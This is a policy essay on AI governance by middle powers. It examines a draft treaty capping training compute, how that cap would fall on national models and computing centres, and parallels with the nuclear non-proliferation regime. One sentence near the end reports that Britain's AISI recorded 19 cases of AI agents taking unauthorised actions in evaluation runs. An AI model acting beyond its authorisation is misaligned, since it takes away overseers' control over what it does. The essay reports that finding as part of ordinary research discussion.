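Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. None has a developer that has trained a model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53. Their paper is a draft, but they read the legal texts clause by clause instead of counting AI laws, so they can show which duties the texts contain.

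The researchers looked for provisions on assessing risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these areas, and eleven have some in all four. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and the rest are in documents such as guidance and national strategies. Only five jurisdictions have more than one provision in every area. Outside the EU, none legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

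The prohibitions concern what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what an AI system can do. For example, a law against using AI to make sexual images of children applies once somebody has made them, while a rule for developers could require them to build models that do not produce such images. Almost all the bodies that evaluate models lack the power to act on what they find, so an institute that discovers a dangerous ability might be able to do little more than publish a warning.

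The EU has gone furthest, with an AI Act that requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Other countries may follow, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. The Call's endorsers outside the EU are asking companies for mandatory tests, but so far few, if any, of these endorsers require such tests at home.

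### Whether these rules influence the superpowers

Leicht's objection to controlling American developers through foreign markets applies to most of these efforts. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, no international text can bind a US government that considers control over its AI industry a strategic necessity. He thinks middle powers should focus on how people use AI within their borders. Events since September mostly support him. Trump rejected international governance at the UN, and in Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

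Schwab and colleagues concede that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that restrain frontier companies. They argue that these countries can still build what any later agreement would need, such as common definitions, testing bodies and incident reports. They can also close many gaps in their own laws without waiting for agreement on which AI abilities to ban. This is a good case for these measures, but it does not show that they would change what the superpowers do.

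Whether European AI rules spread to other markets depends partly on what developers have to change. Christoph, cited by Schwab and colleagues, expects companies to sell the same model everywhere and add paperwork for European customers. Iradukunda, whom they also cite, replies that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety measures in the model itself. Making a separate version for each market would be expensive, so the European rules could become the worldwide standard.

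The safeguard that ended the June suspension reached customers in every country, which gives some support to Iradukunda's view. But Washington had shut the model down completely, while the EU can only threaten Anthropic's European sales.

Chatham House predicts that meaningful coordination will be feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. The cross-border hacks of summer 2026 were a mild test of this prediction. Within about ten weeks, governments had produced both the Call and the US–China channel. Neither is binding, so an incident of that size was apparently enough to start talks but not to make governments accept limits. A more harmful incident might have a greater effect, though it could also make the superpowers more secretive.

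### Countries that want both limits and their own AI

Many governments support international oversight while funding their own AI. The Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and the UAE endorsed the Call and directly support national models. Germany also endorsed it and is planning the Frontier AI Initiative with France. India has many national projects and hosted the Delhi summit, but did not endorse the Call.

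So far, governments can endorse the Call and run national AI programmes without real contradiction, because the Call does not stop anyone from training a model. Any capability threshold that an international institution set near the frontier would affect American and Chinese companies long before it affected national models. Endorsing the Call therefore places almost no restriction on a national programme, which probably made it easier for countries as different as Norway, Kenya and the UAE to agree. A compute limit low enough to cover these governments' own training runs would be much more restrictive.

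## How national programmes would fare under a treaty

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would have that effect. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, to leave a margin of safety against unpredictable abilities. The table compares the ban with the national models discussed earlier.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the ban threshold | Could the developer repeat the run? |
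|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 | No |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | At most 3.9 × 10^24 | At most 3.9 | Probably not |
| Apertus 8B (Switzerland) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.72 | Yes, with approval |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.72 | Yes, with approval |
| Sarvam 30B (India) | 2.3 × 10^23 | 0.23 | Yes, with approval |

Switzerland could keep Apertus 70B, because the draft lets people go on using existing models, but it could not train a successor the same way. Turning the compute rule round gives the largest model that would still be legal:

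Parameters = 10^24 ÷ (6 × training tokens)

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Apertus was, could legally have at most about 11 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model would be legal only if it were trained on 2.4 trillion tokens or fewer, less than a sixth of what Apertus used. Mixture-of-experts models could be larger, since only their active parameters count. With the 12 trillion tokens that Sarvam AI used, a legal model could have about 14 billion active parameters, compared with roughly 10 billion in Sarvam 105B. India could therefore continue much as before, and Switzerland could switch to a similar design.

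The draft is stricter about reinforcement learning, which Sarvam AI used extensively, because it limits any training after the main run to 10^23 FLOP. A national laboratory would also need the agency's permission to try, in a run above 10^22 FLOP, a method that is not on the approved list.

Programmes that adapt existing models would have the least trouble. A government could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 24 billion more tokens without needing approval, and on about 240 billion before it reached the limit. Distilling a stronger model into a 32-billion-parameter one, using 4 billion tokens of the stronger model's answers, would take less than a tenth of the compute that requires approval. The canton of Ticino, which adapted Apertus for translation, could probably continue as before. But nobody could publish a much stronger base model, so a country that adapts GLM-5.2 today might still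 be adapting the same model in ten years.

Governments could ask for exemptions for some specialised programmes. The draft mentions medical technology, which would help Turkey's health model, and South Korea could argue that a shipbuilding model is just as safe. Britain's fund could still buy shares in AI companies, but a company working on better ways to train general-purpose models might have to change its business.

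### National computing centres

Nearly every public AI computing centre would exceed the draft's limit of 16 H100s and would have to admit inspectors. CNAS's index only includes infrastructure projects of at least $2 million, which would have bought about 64 H100s in 2025. The draft's examples include "every supercomputer", so the rule would also cover Alps, the Swiss machine that was used to train Apertus and that produces weather forecasts.

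The government would keep its centre but would have to list each chip, with its location and serial number where available, and update the list every 90 days. It would need to give 14 days' notice and get the agency's approval before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction.

A centre with 4,096 H100s could finish the largest legal training run in about a week. It could spend the rest of the year running existing models, adapting them and doing scientific research. If inspectors insisted on slow cables between the chips to prevent secret training, the centre would also lose some of its permitted training. Many large simulations would suffer too, because they need fast connections. The agency could instead restrict numerical precision, which helps to tell AI work from other work.

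A ministry could still keep 16 chips without inspection, provided they were not near or connected to others. On the assumptions used earlier for a country cut off from foreign AI, 16 chips running a 70-billion-parameter model could serve about 8,000 office workers, which is probably enough for a foreign ministry's confidential translations. The draft treaty would affect the EU's planned gigafactories more, since the training runs it allows do not require 100,000 chips.

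### The unequal effect of a freeze

Companies that already have models above the draft's compute limit would keep them. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 66 times as much compute as the draft allows, and Grok 4 500 times as much. Other countries could not train models to match them, and the draft gives those countries no right to use anyone else's model without the owner's consent.

A freeze would also make losing access to a closed model more serious. In 2026, a country that was cut off could expect open-weight developers to match the model within months. If nobody could train a replacement, the country might wait indefinitely, and Washington would gain leverage from every closed model that American companies had finished before the freeze.

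But the gap would stop growing. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise 2.4-fold each year, or 33-fold over four years. Few national budgets can grow that fast. Under the ceiling, a new Swiss or Indian model could be as large as a new American one, and it would stay useful for years because it would have few newer competitors. A freeze would make a modest national model a better investment than it is now.

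How soon latecomers could catch up depends on how fast training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a legal model matches one that used k times the permitted compute after:

Years = ln k ÷ ln g

For GPT-5, k is 66. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, legal models would match it in just under four years. If the treaty's research ban slowed improvement to 20 percent a year, they would need 23 years, so the ban would keep latecomers behind as well as delay superintelligence.

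Finke considers a ceiling closer to today's frontier, without assuming a research ban. Methods and data would keep improving, and a latecomer with enough chips to train at the ceiling would be roughly equal to the leaders. A government that mainly wants equality should prefer this arrangement, although reaching the ceiling might cost billions. One that mainly fears superintelligence has good reason to want the lower ceiling and accept the inequality.

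Any treaty that exempts existing models gives countries a reason to train one quickly before it takes effect. Repeating the Apertus training run would take about 90 days, so several governments could do it during the negotiations. The NPT avoided a similar rush because it opened for signature in 1968 but recognises only countries that had tested a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. An AI treaty could likewise exempt only models finished before the talks began, though it could not recall any weights that developers had published since then.

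### The nuclear bargain applied to AI

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), non-nuclear states forgo nuclear weapons (Article II) and accept inspections (Article III) in return for civilian nuclear technology (Article IV) and a promise of disarmament talks (Article VI). UNODA publishes the full text.

An AI treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would have fairer inspections than the NPT, which does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept them. American and Chinese data centres would face the same checks as Swiss ones. Decision-making would be less fair, because the AI treaty's council would start with two members, while the IAEA's board has 35.

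The equivalent of Article IV would be guaranteed access to AI for countries that agree not to train powerful models. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. These arrangements work because running a power station requires neither of the two processes that lead to a bomb. Safe and dangerous uses of AI can't be separated in this way, because a model that finds software flaws for a hospital can also find them for an attacker. The supplier would therefore want to monitor its customers, and they would have to trust the supplier with their secrets.

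*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict the most advanced chips to participating countries. That is an incentive to join, but chips alone don't provide access to the best existing models. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose supply fails for political reasons, and an AI agency could similarly store copies of leading models and run them for members that had lost access. Members would feel the loss of a model sooner than the loss of a fuel supply, because reactor fuel lasts for a year or more, whereas a company can switch off a model within minutes. The models' owners would probably resist, and the stored copies would be an obvious target for thieves.

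An AI version of the NPT's Article VI would have to cover the models above the limit that the superpowers already have. Scher and colleagues' draft requires the superpowers to stop training immediately, which is more than the NPT required of the nuclear powers, but it does not require them to share or retire these models. A timetable for doing so would make the bargain more equal. However, sharing the models would spread dangerous abilities, and nobody could prove that an owner had deleted every copy.

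Weaker countries would also want promises about their security. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how devices built into AI chips might enforce such promises. A leading state could promise nuclear-armed countries not to develop technology that undermines their deterrents, or promise countries without nuclear weapons not to deploy powerful new conventional weapons against them. Under either promise, if the leader may otherwise continue to advance, it could be far ahead by the time someone invents a threat the agreement did not foresee. A ceiling on training reduces this problem because it holds the leader back too.

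### Why the nuclear record makes some states wary

The NPT review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue". The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports a warning from its disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, that nuclear powers that neglect Article VI are wrong to expect others to keep their promises.

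Inspections do not guarantee a country's safety either. The United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. The agency's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations, but a government that must declare its data centres to possible enemies will still take the attack into account. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded it.

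India refused to join the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 2008, the countries that supply nuclear technology nonetheless exempted it from their usual restrictions, so it gained access to much of the civilian nuclear trade without giving up its weapons. Indian negotiators may reasonably expect that holding out against an unequal AI treaty would also benefit India.

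Yet the unequal bargain has lasted. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that the American defence secretary Robert McNamara thought eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Only China and, secretly, Israel did. The superpowers cooperated to keep the number low. According to research discussed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they did so only once each was vulnerable to the other and both saw an interest in stopping the spread. The United States and China do not yet share such a view of AI.

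### Latency

Latency is the ability to develop a forbidden capability quickly because the material and skills are already in place. Japan is the standard nuclear example. It has no nuclear weapons, but has advanced rockets, experienced engineers and about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of the plutonium is stored in Britain and France, but the nearly nine tonnes in Japan would be enough for about a thousand bombs, using the IAEA's figure of eight kilograms per bomb. Other countries tolerate this mainly because inspectors monitor the material closely and because Japan, which relies on American protection, has little reason to build a bomb.

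A national computing centre creates the same kind of latency. The table shows how long centres of different sizes would take to complete a forbidden run if all their chips worked at the speed assumed earlier for the H100.

| Centre | To reach 10^24 FLOP | To match GPT-5's compute | To match Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 chips, as used for A.X K1 | 19 days | 3.4 years | 26 years |
| 4,096 chips, as used for Apertus | 7 days | 1.3 years | 10 years |
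| 27,500 chips, as planned for Noetra | 1 day | 10 weeks | 1.4 years |
| 100,000 chips, as in an EU gigafactory | 7 hours | 19 days | 5 months |

Newer chips would be faster, and a country would also need people who can train such a model, but the differences are still large enough to matter. Inspectors would have more than a year to notice a centre like the Swiss one trying to match GPT-5, but less than three weeks at a gigafactory. The five days that the draft gives an accused government to explain itself would take about a quarter of the time available at a gigafactory. A treaty could reduce the risk by requiring slower connections between the chips, or by spreading the chips over several sites that inspectors can still reach.

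Latency is more dangerous in countries outside the treaty. Finke thinks members might have legal grounds to leave if a non-member came close to overtaking them, since international law allows withdrawal after some fundamental changes of circumstances.

South Africa shows that a country can give up even finished weapons. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991. The IAEA then checked production records against the remaining uranium, with unusually full cooperation from the government. The same check would not work for a secret AI model, because a country cannot show inspectors that no copy of a file exists.

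### Whether national programmes make a treaty harder

The number of extra sites to monitor is probably the smallest problem. CNAS's index lists about 109 infrastructure projects outside the United States and China, while the IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Checking what AI chips are doing is harder than counting nuclear material, but public centres are easy to find because they have budgets, addresses and staff.

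Knowledge is harder to contain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends protecting not only chips but also algorithms, valuable training data and models that could automate AI research. Each new national laboratory is another place from which these could leak. Better laboratories also reduce the time gained by a pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up with them in a couple of years. A well-funded joint laboratory of the kind Leicht describes could catch up much sooner.

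National programmes also create companies and agencies with a reason to oppose limits. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act, after lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Act still regulated those models, but it required only documentation and testing. A company would fight much harder against limits that threatened its main product.

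### Whether they make one easier

The best argument in favour is that a treaty needs experts who are neither American nor Chinese. Sweden explored nuclear weapons for years before giving up the idea in the 1960s, and put much of its expertise to peaceful use. Sigvard Eklund, who had led reactor development at the Swedish state's atomic energy company, ran the IAEA from 1961 to 1981. Engineers who have trained a model like Apertus would know what a normal run looks like and might notice when an operator's account was implausible. The draft lets only American and Chinese inspectors approve training runs, so it would waste much of this expertise.

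Independent testing would also help and does not require a national model. Britain's AISI learns more about dangerous abilities by testing the best foreign models than it could by training a weaker one, but it needs continued access to those models and secure facilities of its own. Schwab and colleagues report that AISI recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions across ten evaluation runs.

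Nuclear history gives some support to the claim that a national programme earns a country a say in international governance. The IAEA's statute reserves seats on its board for members with the most advanced civilian nuclear technology, and Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, regularly holds one. Scher and colleagues say their council might admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands or South Korea could claim such leverage because of their chip industries, but a language model that lags behind the leading ones would be a weak basis for the claim.

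A national fallback model could plausibly also make a government less afraid of dependence and so more willing to accept limits, but a stored open-weight model would provide most of the same reassurance. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons plans partly because it expected American help in a war, so a believable promise from a supplier may reassure a government more than a national substitute would.

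### Which designs fit a treaty

| Programme | What inspectors could check | Latency | What it offers a treaty | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-testing institute | Its few chips and its security | Low | Evidence and trained staff | Very good |
| Public computing centre | The number of chips and their use | Depends on size | A place to try out inspection methods | Good |
| Civilian language model | Code, data and compute | Low to moderate | Engineers who understand training | Good below the limit |
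| Secret military model | Very little | Unknown | Almost nothing | Poor |

A testing institute is the safest choice for a government that wants to prepare for a treaty but does not know whether there will be one. The institute is useful either way and needs few chips of its own.

A public centre could volunteer for inspections before any treaty requires them. Switzerland, for example, could let foreign experts check whether the records of a new training run on Alps match the power and network measurements. That would test the methods on a real machine without exposing an American or Chinese company's secrets. Scher and colleagues also suggest placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner left the treaty. Few middle powers would dare to confiscate a superpower's chips, but a country that already ran an inspected centre would at least have the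 staff to do it.

For a civilian language model, openness matters about as much as size. Apertus 70B is too large for the draft's limit, but its developers disclosed enough about how they made it for inspectors to check most of their account. A model small enough to be legal would be harder to verify if the company that made it disclosed none of this.

A secret military model has the opposite effect, even if it is small. Rivals cannot see that it is small, so they may assume it is large and start a secret project of their own. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a large weapons programme elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) lists undeclared sites and foreign procurement among the gaps that secret weapons programmes exploit. A government could exploit the same gaps by buying AI chips through front companies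 and using them at an undeclared site. An army can avoid much of this suspicion by adapting an existing model at a declared site. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive facilities, so the army could keep its data secret while inspectors confirmed that it was not training anything above the limit.
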